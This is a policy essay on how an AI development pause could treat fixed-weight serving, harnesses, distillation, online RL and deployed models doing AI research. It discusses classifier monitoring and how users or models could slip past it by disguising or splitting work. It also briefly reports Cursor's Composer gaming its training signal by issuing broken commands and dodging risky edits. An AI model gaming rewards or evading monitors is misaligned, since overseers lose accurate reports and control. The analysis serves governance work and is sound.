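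Even a very accurate warhead might fail to destroy an underground missile silo, because the silo can survive a nuclear explosion that is slightly too far away, as Kristensen explains in a passage quoted in The National Interest's *The "Super-Fuze"*. The new fuze makes up for part of the error in aim by adjusting the height of the explosion, so a warhead that would have flown just past the silo can explode in the air above it. More warheads can therefore destroy their targets without being more powerful or flying straighter. The Federation of American Scientists' *Warhead “Super-Fuze” Increases Targeting Capability Of US SSBN Force* reports that all American submarine warheads could destroy hardened targets by 2017, up from about 20% a decade earlier.

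The factor of three is an estimate by outside critics. It is much better established that the fuze was an upgrade, because officials said so themselves. In a 1997 plan, the Energy Department said the new fuze was meant to let the W76 take advantage of the greater accuracy of its missile, the D5. Rear Admiral George Nanos, then in charge of the navy's missile programme, complained at about the same time that the existing fuze could set the explosion at the right height only for "urban industrial targets". The Federation of American Scientists, where Kristensen works, contrasts this openness with the British government's description of the fuze as a mere replacement.

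The public assurances and the critics' claim can both be true if "new capability" means a new type of weapon or a new mission, but not if it means being able to destroy targets that the same warhead could not reliably destroy before. Obama's statement did not settle which meaning applied. The government wrote the promise, carried out the work and judged whether the work was consistent with the promise, and no outside body had the power to overrule it.

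This case comes closest of the four to a problem specific to AI. The fuze is separate from the nuclear explosive, so engineers could improve it without the explosive tests that the moratorium banned. Similarly, a pause that freezes only a model's weights lets the operator improve the harness and truthfully describe the work as support for an existing product. A rule on capability would have to apply to the model and its harness together.

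More than a decade passed between the 1997 plan and the claim that every submarine warhead could destroy a silo, which gave a rival government time to notice and respond, whereas a new harness can reach every user of a model overnight. But software is easier to test. Nobody can fire a nuclear missile at a silo to check the estimate of three, so the warhead dispute rests on calculation, which is partly why it has lasted. A dispute about a harness need not rest on calculation, because an evaluator can give a model the same thousand tasks with the old harness and with the new one.

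### Virus research and the agency waiver

In October 2014 the US government stopped releasing new money for certain gain-of-function experiments, which give a virus new or stronger properties. According to HHS, the federal health department, the pause applied to projects that "reasonably may be anticipated" to give certain dangerous attributes to influenza viruses or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The Congressional Research Service reported that agencies also told their contractors to stop such work, but that privately funded scientists were only asked to join voluntarily.

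*Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, from the National Institutes of Health, a major funder of this work, includes two provisions that let research continue. The pause did not cover describing or testing naturally occurring viruses, unless a researcher could reasonably expect the tests to make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. The head of a funding agency could also exempt a project that was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security".

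The pause halted 21 projects already under way. Agencies used the waiver to let 10 of them, all on influenza or MERS, restart over the following years while the pause was still in force. Francis Collins, then the director of the NIH, gave these figures to the New York Times, as Newser reported in *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

The other 11 studies were never clearly released from the pause. The NIH lifted it on 19 December 2017, when the health department introduced a new system for reviewing such proposals (NIH, 2017). *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies* reports that officials had still not decided that day what would happen to a handful of the stopped studies. Collins thought the 11 were probably obsolete and expected researchers who wanted to resume to submit new proposals. In practice, the temporary halt had cancelled those studies. A pause could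 do the same to an AI company's half-finished repair, since a fix designed for one version of a product may be useless three years later.

Critics have long argued that the pause and the policies that followed failed to restrict the most dangerous experiments, Reason (2025) reported. One dispute concerns work in Wuhan that the NIH was funding in 2016. The researchers proposed to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses and of the MERS virus, then test whether the results could infect animal and human cells. NIH managers flagged the proposal and sent it to an internal committee, which allowed the work to go ahead, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group with a firm view of the matter, so its reading of the emails deserves some caution. The committee decided whether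 an experiment counted as gain-of-function research. This matters because if it decided an experiment did not count, the researchers needed no waiver and the project would not appear among the ten exceptions.

An AI regulator that published only its waivers would leave the same gap, because its findings that an update is not a capability change would go unpublished. Operators would prefer such a finding to a waiver, which concedes that the update is a capability change. The regulator would need to record both kinds of decision, with reasons, and somebody outside the companies and the agency should be able to read them.

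The waiver would also be hard to apply to software that changes so often. Officials had 21 projects to consider, each with a grant, a named scientist and a written plan. The operator of a popular model may change its serving software every day and run thousands of fine-tuning jobs for customers. No agency head could review every change and job, so a waiver could work only for rare, large cases. The test of reasonable anticipation is also poorly suited to AI. A virologist can often say in advance which property an experiment might strengthen, whereas AI developers regularly learn what a training run has done by testing the model afterwards. A rule that relied on anticipation alone would excuse an operator who genuinely did not foresee what its model could do.

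American policy on these viruses has since become stricter. The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* says that a new federal policy includes "an explicit prohibition" on dangerous gain-of-function research, and that projects identified as possibly in that category stay paused until the NIH sets detailed requirements.

### Which wording held

The judgements below are inferences from the four cases, and four is a small number.

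| Wording | Where drafters used it | How well it held | Trouble when applied to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-for-like replacement | WEPCO's defence; part of the EPA's 2003 rule | Courts rejected both | Retraining does not swap one part for an equal one |
| A stated purpose | Battleship rebuilds; official descriptions of warhead work | Clearer when joined to a number; weak when the owner alone judged it | One training run can serve several purposes |
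| A number | 3,000 tons per ship; 20% of replacement value | Tonnage matched the treaty's main limit; cost did not match the law's concern with pollution | Computing power is countable, but a small run can bring a large gain |
| Case-by-case decision | EPA's five factors; virus research waivers | Lasted longest, with many complaints about uncertainty or laxity | Far too many changes to judge one at a time |

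A numerical limit seems to work when it measures what the freeze is meant to limit. The 20% rule measured spending, but the Clean Air Act was meant to limit pollution, so a cheap part could add a lot of pollution and still be exempt. Cost worked better as a backstop. Another EPA rule, already in place, treated a plant as new once its owner had replaced parts worth more than half the cost of a comparable new facility, even if pollution stayed the same. This rule stopped owners from rebuilding a whole plant one part at a time, but it didn't exempt work that fell below the threshold. During a pause, a limit on the total computing power used on a deployed model could serve the same purpose, alongside a separate test of whether the model had improved.

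The results of case-by-case judgement depend heavily on who is judging. The EPA did not own Port Washington and had no stake in keeping it open, whereas the NIH was judging research it had chosen to fund and the American government was judging its own warheads. The five factors are vague enough that an interested party could use them to reach almost any answer. They worked at Port Washington largely because an outside agency applied them and a court then reviewed its decision. Regulators of medical devices and nuclear plants have gone further by setting up standing procedures for reviewing changes.

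An exemption is also safer in the statute than in an agency's regulations. The EPA's 20% rule failed because Congress had written "any physical change", and the agency could exempt only trivial changes by regulation. The broad wording reported for the House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could limit the new regulator in the same way. It might be able to exempt a corrected typing error in a model's instructions but not a customer's fine-tuning job. American courts have also become less willing to defer to agencies since the power plant cases, so the regulator should not count on them to uphold a broader exemption. If the bill's sponsors want to let an insurer keep training a model to sort its letters, the safest course is to say so in the Act.

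## Setting rules for serving a model whose weights stay fixed

The operator of a chat model can improve it without changing its weights by choosing how many copies to run, how long the model works on each answer, what it remembers and which tools it may use. These choices can make a large difference. In September 2026 ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI models, published two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% with one harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with another.

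### What an operator can still change

Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* lists standing instructions, tools, a file system, a browser, helper agents, the logic that hands work from one model to another, and logs as parts of a harness. The table below covers these parts more broadly, adds the serving system's settings, and sorts nine kinds of change by their effect. The sorting is an inference from how each setting works.

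| Change | What the operator does | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | Runs the same model on more chips | Cost and total output |
| Numerical precision | Uses shorter numbers in the model's arithmetic | Cost; answers may get slightly worse |
| Serving code | Handles requests faster or in larger batches | Cost and speed |
| System instructions | Rewrites the standing text that guides the model | Capability, usually modestly |
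| Context length | Lets the model take in more text at once | Capability on long tasks |
| Reasoning effort | Lets the model work longer before it answers | Capability, often at a higher cost |
| Tools | Lets the model run code, search or operate software | Capability |
| Memory | Carries more over from earlier steps or conversations | Capability on long tasks |
| Routing between models | Sends each request to a cheaper or a stronger model | Cost or capability, depending on the direction |

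Changing the number of copies, the numerical precision or the serving code comes closest to affecting only cost, but these changes also have side effects. Running ten times as many copies doesn't improve any single answer, but the model does ten times as much work, and a harness can assign several copies to one problem.

Cheaper serving also makes later reinforcement learning cheaper, because generating rollouts is a form of inference. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* describes how Cognition generated rollouts for its coding model in a four-bit number format, which gave two to three times the output of eight-bit or sixteen-bit formats. The lower precision made the model's outputs differ from those the training software expected, so Cognition also had to adjust its training method. An operator who found a similar saving during a pause could pass it on to customers immediately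 and use it for reinforcement learning later.

A rule that freezes weights and identifies the model by a cryptographic fingerprint should allow listed conversions to lower-precision formats, because these change the fingerprint without any training. The operator could register each converted file, and an inspector could repeat the conversion from the original to check that it matches.

### One model in two harnesses

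ARC-AGI-3, the test behind the two scores, is a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games.

ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which shortens long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort.

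| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The two published scores come from the best run in each harness, and those runs used different levels of reasoning effort. With maximum effort in both, the gap is about 36 points. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

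More reasoning helped a lot in the Standard harness, where Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum, although it did better with no reasoning than with a little. The maximum setting was also the cheapest of the six, presumably because the model wasted fewer moves when it thought longer about each one. In the adapter, effort made almost no difference because the score was already near the top, so a cap on reasoning effort would have held Astra back mainly in the Standard harness. More generally, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes gains from extra reasoning time as typically levelling off.

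Astra also used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter, the better harness, across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that it solved in both harnesses. ARC Prize found that adapter runs overall were about 3.66 times faster. These results weaken a reassurance from Barnett, who suggests that if a model needs a lot of computing power at run time to become dangerous, it may get that power only in large clusters that inspectors already monitor. Monitoring would help against an operator who increases capability through longer reasoning, but it would not help much against a better harness, because a change that raises the score while using less computing power would not look suspicious to someone monitoring the chips.

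OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained why memory matters so much in these games. It describes an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

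OpenAI wants its models to score well, but ARC Prize's own figures for Astra support the same conclusion. The figures do not show that OpenAI could raise Astra's abilities by 37 points during a pause. The company already uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, and trains its models to work with them, so its customers had most of this benefit from the start. An operator whose product still lacked such memory might gain a lot by adding it. The scores also come from small games with fixed rules, which ARC Prize warns are much simpler than the real world.

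Evidence from programming is closer to what operators sell. LangChain's *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* reports that changing only the harness moved the company's coding agent from the top 30 to the top 5 on Terminal Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. According to a summary on daily.dev, the score rose from 52.8% to 66.5% with GPT-5.2-Codex throughout. The new harness made the model check its work, gave it more information about its environment and detected when it was repeating itself. LangChain also adjusted the reasoning budget, which may account for some of the gain. The company has a reason to publicise such results because it makes tools for building agents, but a gain of 13.7 points is plausible for this kind of work.

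Other companies can make these changes without the operator's help. Cursor (2025), which makes a code editor, adapted its harness to OpenAI's Codex models although it doesn't control their weights. According to ZenML, Cursor found that dropping the model's earlier reasoning cut performance by 30%. Strands Agents, which offers an open-source harness, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with its harness, against 30.16% on the official leaderboard. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the two scores probably cover different games, because ARC Prize doesn't publish the games used for the official score. A rule that binds only the model's operator would still leave many others free to build better harnesses around the same model.

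### What the MIRI draft leaves unsettled

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is inconsistent about work that leaves a model's weights unchanged. Its definition of frontier methods exempts such work, including prompting. But in their notes on Article VIII, which restricts research, they count advances in inference algorithms as part of the progress the agreement must stop.

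The binding text of Article VIII does not settle whether inference research is restricted. Its list of restricted research includes better methods for training general-purpose systems but not better methods for running them. However, the list only gives examples, and the article restricts any research that would materially advance towards superintelligence. The agency's research division could therefore decide that some inference research is restricted. The division is also responsible for answering companies' questions about what is restricted.

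Compaction could be hard to classify. The harness summarises a long conversation and gives the model the summary, which sounds like prompting. But an engineer who invents a better way to do this has also improved how a model works at run time, and may have made it noticeably more capable. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the work is exempt or prohibited.

Drafters could reduce the confusion by separating the use of known methods from the search for new ones. An operator could use any harness technique already in service or published when the pause begins, but would need approval to research new techniques for raising general capability. This rule would resemble the draft's approved list of training techniques but be harder to enforce. Heule and Katz write in *Continually improving our agent harness* that Cursor's engineers treat their harness like any other ambitious software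 product, forming ideas and testing them against real use. The engineers spend weeks fitting it to each new model, and few of those adjustments would look like research to an inspector.

The notes on Article VII have a related ambiguity. They list running "extant versions of" ChatGPT as a legitimate use of AI chips, but ChatGPT is a product made of several models, a harness and ordinary software. If "version" refers to the weights, OpenAI could rebuild everything around them. If it refers to the whole product, adding a search tool might create a version that the agreement doesn't permit.

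The draft would also let its technical agency restrict serving settings to make inspection easier. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a cluster with slow cables can be able to serve a model but not train one. Article VII would let the agency limit those connections, chip speed and numerical precision. An operator might therefore have to ask the agency before switching to a four-bit format, even though the change only saves money.

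### Distillation makes another model

Operators can also cut costs through distillation, or training a cheaper model on a larger one's outputs. Distillation produces a new set of weights, so a rule for unchanged models shouldn't cover it, even though the larger model's weights don't change and customers may see the switch as a cheaper plan for the same product.

Operators have a strong financial motive to move suitable work to a cheaper, specialised model, because they might save a lot. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports a comparison in which Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, cost an average of $0.44 per programming task, against $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. These figures are not evidence that Cursor distilled Composer from another company's model.

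The MIRI draft covers distillation only by implication. Training the smaller model counts as a training run, and the tighter post-training limit applies if that model predates the agreement. The draft's definition of frontier methods also includes data generation, which matches the larger model's role in distillation.

Counting the computation is harder. Suppose an operator trains a model with 8 billion weights on 100 billion tokens generated by a model with 100 billion weights. By the usual rules of thumb, the training takes about 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹, or 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is under the draft's monitoring threshold. Generating the tokens takes about 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹¹, or 2 × 10²² FLOP, about four times as much as the training. The draft appears not to count this computation, because generating tokens does not itself optimise any weights.

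The smaller model will often be weaker than its source, but it could still be much better than any earlier model that cost as little to run. The same money would then buy more copies and more attempts at each task. A thief could also run the model on less powerful hardware. The operator should therefore have to register it as a new model and test it, even if the only aim is to save electricity. The simplest rule would forbid distillation until the pause ends. That would forgo a real saving in chips and energy, so a regulator might reasonably allow distillation for narrow products such as the insurer's letter sorter.

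### What live traffic supplies

Serving a frozen model to customers also produces material for training the next one. Logs record what people asked and what the model did, and ratings record whether they liked it. In an A/B test, the operator gives one version to a random group of users and another to the rest, then compares the results. Some companies retrain their products on users' behaviour, and Cursor has published unusually detailed accounts of how it does this.

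Cursor's autocomplete feature, Tab, was handling more than 400 million requests a day in 2025. Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how Cursor trained it on the suggestions that programmers accepted and rejected. In a simplified example, the training software gives an accepted suggestion 0.75 points, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected score for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which equals *p* − 0.25. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model to make a suggestion only when the user is more than 25% likely to accept it. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than before, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

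The method's calculation for adjusting the weights works only with actions taken by the version it is updating. After each update, Cursor therefore has to release the new version to users and collect their reactions again, which took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025.

Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, which carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into scores, adjusts all the weights and tests the result. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied reply. These gains are modest, but Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours.

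Cursor releases these versions behind an option called Auto, so a user can get a new version without choosing it. Anyone drafting a freeze would have to name the version in service at a specific hour, because "the current Composer" could refer to a different version later the same day.

A limit on each training run also works poorly for the frequent updates, because small updates add up. Suppose an operator trains a model with 100 billion weights on two billion tokens every five hours. Each update takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, far below the MIRI draft's threshold for approval. After a year and roughly 1,750 updates, the total would be about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 21 times the draft's limit on a single post-training run. Serving customers would already produce the rollouts, so the operator wouldn't need to generate them separately.

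Such training can also change a model in ways nobody planned, so it would be a mistake to treat it as routine upkeep. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded examples with broken commands instead of penalising them. It also learned to ask questions to avoid making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor corrected both problems, the second after monitoring revealed it.

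Like Cursor, GitHub learns from its users, though Jain described frequent retraining as unusual for the industry in 2025. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how the company repeatedly revised its code-completion models in response to developers' feedback. The latest model raised the acceptance rate by 12% and produced tokens three times as fast. A pause that permitted this kind of retraining would also allow a good deal of ordinary product improvement.

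### Whether operators may store the data

Freezing the weights would stop these updates, but the traffic would continue, and operators will want to keep the data for use after the pause. Jain's account suggests that a stockpile would be less useful for reinforcement learning than operators might expect from its size. At 400 million requests a day, Tab would handle about 146 billion in a year. All of them would go through the frozen version, so Cursor could calculate its first update after the pause from a huge and relevant sample. But once that update changed the model, the rest of the stockpile would come from an older version. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on data from an older version is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

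Developers could also turn real requests from the stockpile into practice tasks, fine-tune a successor on answers that users accepted, or use ratings to train software that scores a new model's work. These uses depend less on which version produced the data. A company with a large stockpile could probably improve its next model quickly after a one-year pause, but much of the material would be useless after twenty years.

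Operators need logs to bill customers, trace faults, detect break-ins and see whether anybody is using a model for forbidden research, so banning all logs would do more harm than good. A reasonable rule would let operators keep logs for those purposes until a fixed deletion date, but forbid turning them into training sets. Operators could not score accepted and rejected answers for later reinforcement learning, or collect good answers for fine-tuning. The MIRI draft gives some support to this distinction, since its definition of frontier methods includes data curation but does not mention keeping ordinary records.

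The date for deleting logs would matter more than the ban on preparing training sets, because a company that still had its logs could prepare one within days of the pause ending. A regulator would have trouble proving that no copies survived. Deletion would destroy records that safety researchers might want, so an outside body could keep a small sample for them. I would not extend the ban to ratings that an operator uses to find faults, but those should be deleted on the same date.

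### Three possible rules for serving

**Freezing only the weights** would be the easiest option, since an inspector could compare fingerprints and operators could keep changing everything else. Its weakness, as Astra and LangChain's coding agent show, is that a system can become more capable while its weights stay fixed. An operator could also run A/B tests on new harnesses throughout the pause and keep whichever version did best. Fingerprint checks would not detect this steady search for more capability.

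Freezing the weights and configuration would stop the operator from making such gains, but it would also block useful changes. The operator might want to repair a search tool after a website changes, add an instruction to block a phrase that users have found to defeat the safeguards, or replace inefficient serving code. Each change would need an exception, and the regulator would soon be arguing about what counts as routine. Companies would also have a reason to give their models every available tool and the longest permitted reasoning on the day before the freeze.

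This rule would also not cover customers who build their own harnesses. Someone using ChatGPT would have to use the old configuration, while a software company sending requests directly to the same model could keep improving its own harness. The operator could limit the length and reasoning effort of each request, but customers could still split a hard task across many requests.

**Allowing any change that stays within the capability baseline** comes closest to the purpose of a pause. An operator could replace a broken tool or change settings to save money without seeking permission each time, provided tests showed no meaningful gain in capability. Testing would be the main cost. A single run of ARC-AGI-3 with Astra cost about $17,000 to $50,000, and a useful baseline would need many tests. A large company could afford that for a major release, but probably not for every daily edit.

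Tests can also miss improvements. Astra already scores between 96.7% and 99.9% in the adapter, so ARC-AGI-3 can barely measure gains from a better harness. A test in the Standard harness could miss a change to the memory that customers use. Small gains may each fall within the margin of error and still add up, so every version should be compared with the original baseline, not the previous release. Choosing tests that avoid these problems is a large task.

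A workable rule would probably freeze the weights and regulate other settings by their effect. Operators could freely change the number of copies, the precision and the serving code, as long as the model's answers to a fixed set of requests stayed much the same. They could also change instructions immediately to fix a fault or block an attack, but would have to keep a record. New tools, longer contexts, more reasoning, better memory and routing to a stronger model would need a test against the baseline before release. The regulator would not have to deal with most daily changes, and the operator's larger changes would be tested, but outsiders could still build better harnesses.

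## Keeping deployed models from doing AI research

Even if an operator changes neither the weights nor the harness, serving a model can weaken a pause, because a customer or an employee can ask it to help build a better model. Like Barnett's plan, the MIRI draft allows ordinary serving partly on the assumption that such help would make little difference. In their notes on chip monitoring, Scher and colleagues write that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence substantially through inference.

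If the assumption is wrong, the limits on hardware also begin to fail, because the models could find more efficient algorithms without a large training run. Scher and colleagues also think it is much harder to verify that an existing model isn't doing dangerous work than to verify that nobody is training a new one. An inspector can recognise training by the kind of calculation the chips perform, but has to know what a model is working on to recognise research.

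### How much research the models can do

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, a steep rise from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an outside count would be stronger evidence.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) made a comparable claim the same month. It announced an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices outside customers pay. These figures measure use, and OpenAI warns that research as a whole probably won't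 speed up as much. Its agents did very little high-level planning, and more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Anthropic was also more cautious in its August Risk Report than the 26% suggests. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had significantly sped up its research but did not believe AI had doubled its pace.

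*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, a separate budget for chips and full access to the web. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

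The two agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. They tested their ideas on small or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on. Neither agent spent even half of its model budget.

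Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures. They also list several experiments in which agents beat expert humans at narrower tasks that a program can score, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. OpenAI has since released Astra, which is stronger than both models they tested.

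Agents that replace researchers threaten a pause much more than agents that assist them. Scher guesses that if frontier research became a crime, the effort spent on it would fall to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level. If 5% remained and agents made the remaining researchers one and a half times as fast, the total would equal 7.5% of the old effort, which a pause could probably survive. If agents could replace the researchers, the estimate would be of little use, because a secret project would need only chips and a copy of the model.

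On this evidence, the strongest models of autumn 2026 had not reached that point. But the assumption of August 2025 is no longer safe to make about them, since they plainly help people who already know what to try. A pause could reasonably leave weaker models alone and put controls on the newest. There is no agreed measure of how much a model can do for AI research, so a regulator would have to draw that line cautiously. Barnett expects the danger of automated research to be less apparent than more immediate dangers, which will make it harder to win support for the controls.

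### Barring the developers' own researchers

The narrowest control would forbid AI developers to use models for their own capability research but let customers keep using them as before. It would cover the small group of people best placed to build a stronger model with an agent's help. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers.

Scher would treat firms like OpenAI and Anthropic as high-risk organisations, which could serve existing models but not continue frontier research. He does not separately assess the ban on using deployed models for AI research, but many of the verification methods he lists would help enforce it. Inspectors could work full-time inside the company, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. They could oversee monitoring software on work computers and ask for meeting notes, code changes and records of what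 the chips had run.

An AI system could also screen all the company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Scher sees two difficulties. The inspectors would have to know that every required screening had happened, and the model would have to be good at screening, hard to trick and not working against them.

The ban would block some safety research that a pause ought to encourage. Researchers who study how to keep models under human control train and test them much as capability researchers do, and OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. An exemption for safety research would encourage other researchers to label their work "safety". Scher's proposal that high-risk organisations register research plans in advance would help, because inspectors could approve specific safety projects before any agent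 started on them, though he admits that it is hard to predict where a piece of research will lead.

The ban should cover all of the organisation's research, whichever company's models it uses. If it covered only a company's use of its own models, OpenAI's staff could buy access to Claude and Anthropic's to Astra. Even a well-drafted version would not cover a start-up or university group that paid to use the same model.

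### Extending the ban to every user

A ban in the law and in every operator's terms of use would close that gap at little cost. The MIRI draft already bars states from assisting prohibited research, including by hosting it or providing "controlled tools or chips". That might cover an operator whose model did the research, though the draft does not specify whether a chatbot counts as a tool. Most established companies would probably obey. Scher expects the risk of prosecution to deter many people and drive investors away.

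The ban's scope is much harder to define. OpenAI sorts its agents' research work into six phases, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI. The table pairs each phase with an invented example of ordinary work that, to an operator, would look similar.

| Phase | Work on a general-purpose model | Similar work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing which training idea to test next | Choosing which drug candidate to test next |
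| Design | Specifying a new training method | Specifying a way to forecast demand for electricity |
| Build | Writing code that loads text and trains a model | Writing code that loads scans and trains a tumour detector |
| Run | Restarting a training job that crashed | Restarting a weather simulation that crashed |
| Analyse | Plotting test scores from forty experiments | Plotting sales from forty shops |
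| Communicate | Drafting a report on the week's results | Drafting a report on the week's results |

The difference is fairly easy to see in the first two rows, but somebody reading only the code or the request might see none in the other four. Today's agents are most useful in those four rows. In January 2026 the largest category of agent work in OpenAI's research organisation was writing research and infrastructure code, and agents' work monitoring runs has grown noticeably since. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at the engineering but bad at deciding what to do.

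A ban on designing new training methods would miss most of the help that models now give to AI research. A ban on all machine-learning code would cover that help, but it would also affect hospitals, banks and students on introductory courses. The MIRI draft expressly permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, provided that it doesn't advance general abilities.

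The purpose of the work is a better test of whether a use should be allowed than the type of code. The rule would forbid using a model to help train a general-purpose model beyond what the pause allows, or to help find better ways of training or running one. Whether a model could be used to restart a crashed job would then depend on what the job was for. An operator can often find that out when an agent has access to a customer's files and has worked on them for hours, but not when somebody pastes in an error message and asks what it means. The operator should let the model answer such questions, since refusing them would annoy millions of programmers and barely slow anyone's research.

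### Screening requests and actions

Without screening, a ban on using deployed models for AI research depends largely on users' honesty. Scher proposes applying classifiers to everything that passes through a model, including users' requests, the model's output and its use of tools. He considers this automated monitoring one of the best ways to check declared organisations, partly because people need to review only the suspicious cases. Many AI companies already screen for other prohibited uses, such as work on biological weapons. He thinks they could add AI research to the list with little difficulty, but would find it hard to prove to outside inspectors that the screening was comprehensive.

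The system OpenAI described in August 2026 shows how the screening might work. Detectors that use little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's actions, available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The system looks for break-ins, stolen data, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. It does not look for AI research, so an operator would have to build and test new detectors for that.

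OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, with large variations between workloads. An operator with 1,000 chips of monitored inference would need about 200 more. Without them, it would have to serve about a sixth less. The estimate comes from research work with tools, and a short chat about recipes might take less compute to screen. OpenAI told The Register that it would not pass the cost on to customers but did not say how much of its computing power it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the law required screening of all customer traffic, an operator would probably have to raise prices or accept slower service.

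OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects the activity. If the alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, the company pages its safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

That is a sensible default for a few thousand research jobs, but it would not work for the public. Suppose customers start 100 million agent sessions a day and one in 10,000 involves forbidden research. A classifier that catches 90% of the forbidden sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 9,000 correct alerts and about a million false ones each day. If each alert took the full half-hour to resolve, the operator would need about 63,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. It would also interrupt a million innocent customers, most of them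 probably programmers.

Stopping forbidden research is less urgent than stopping a break-in, because an agent usually can't advance AI much in an hour. The operator could let a doubtful session continue, collect evidence over several days and review accounts instead of single requests. It could also screen only agents with tools and leave ordinary chat alone. A spending threshold would narrow the search further but would have to be low. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues used less than $250 of model time a day, well under half of what OpenAI's median researcher was using.

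Classifiers will miss some forbidden work. Scher warns that users or the models themselves may disguise it as something permitted. A user can also split a project across accounts or companies so that no operator sees enough to become suspicious. Classifiers also cover only monitored chips. Because inference needs so few chips, Scher would have high confidence in this method only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. Such coverage is a long way off for models with published weights.

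Customers also have reason to object, because the operator would examine their unpublished code and business plans to find out what they were for, and a regulator might want to see the results. Scher accepts that governments could misuse verification for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research. The law should at least forbid using the alerts for any other purpose.

### Allowing only approved models

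A regulator could avoid judging individual requests by restricting which models the chips may run. Scher considers a list of permitted models, a list of forbidden ones and a size cut-off. He leans towards the permitted list because nobody can reliably show that a model can't do restricted research. To get a model onto the list, a developer might filter its training data, train it to refuse research tasks or try to remove the relevant skills, but none of these methods is robust yet.

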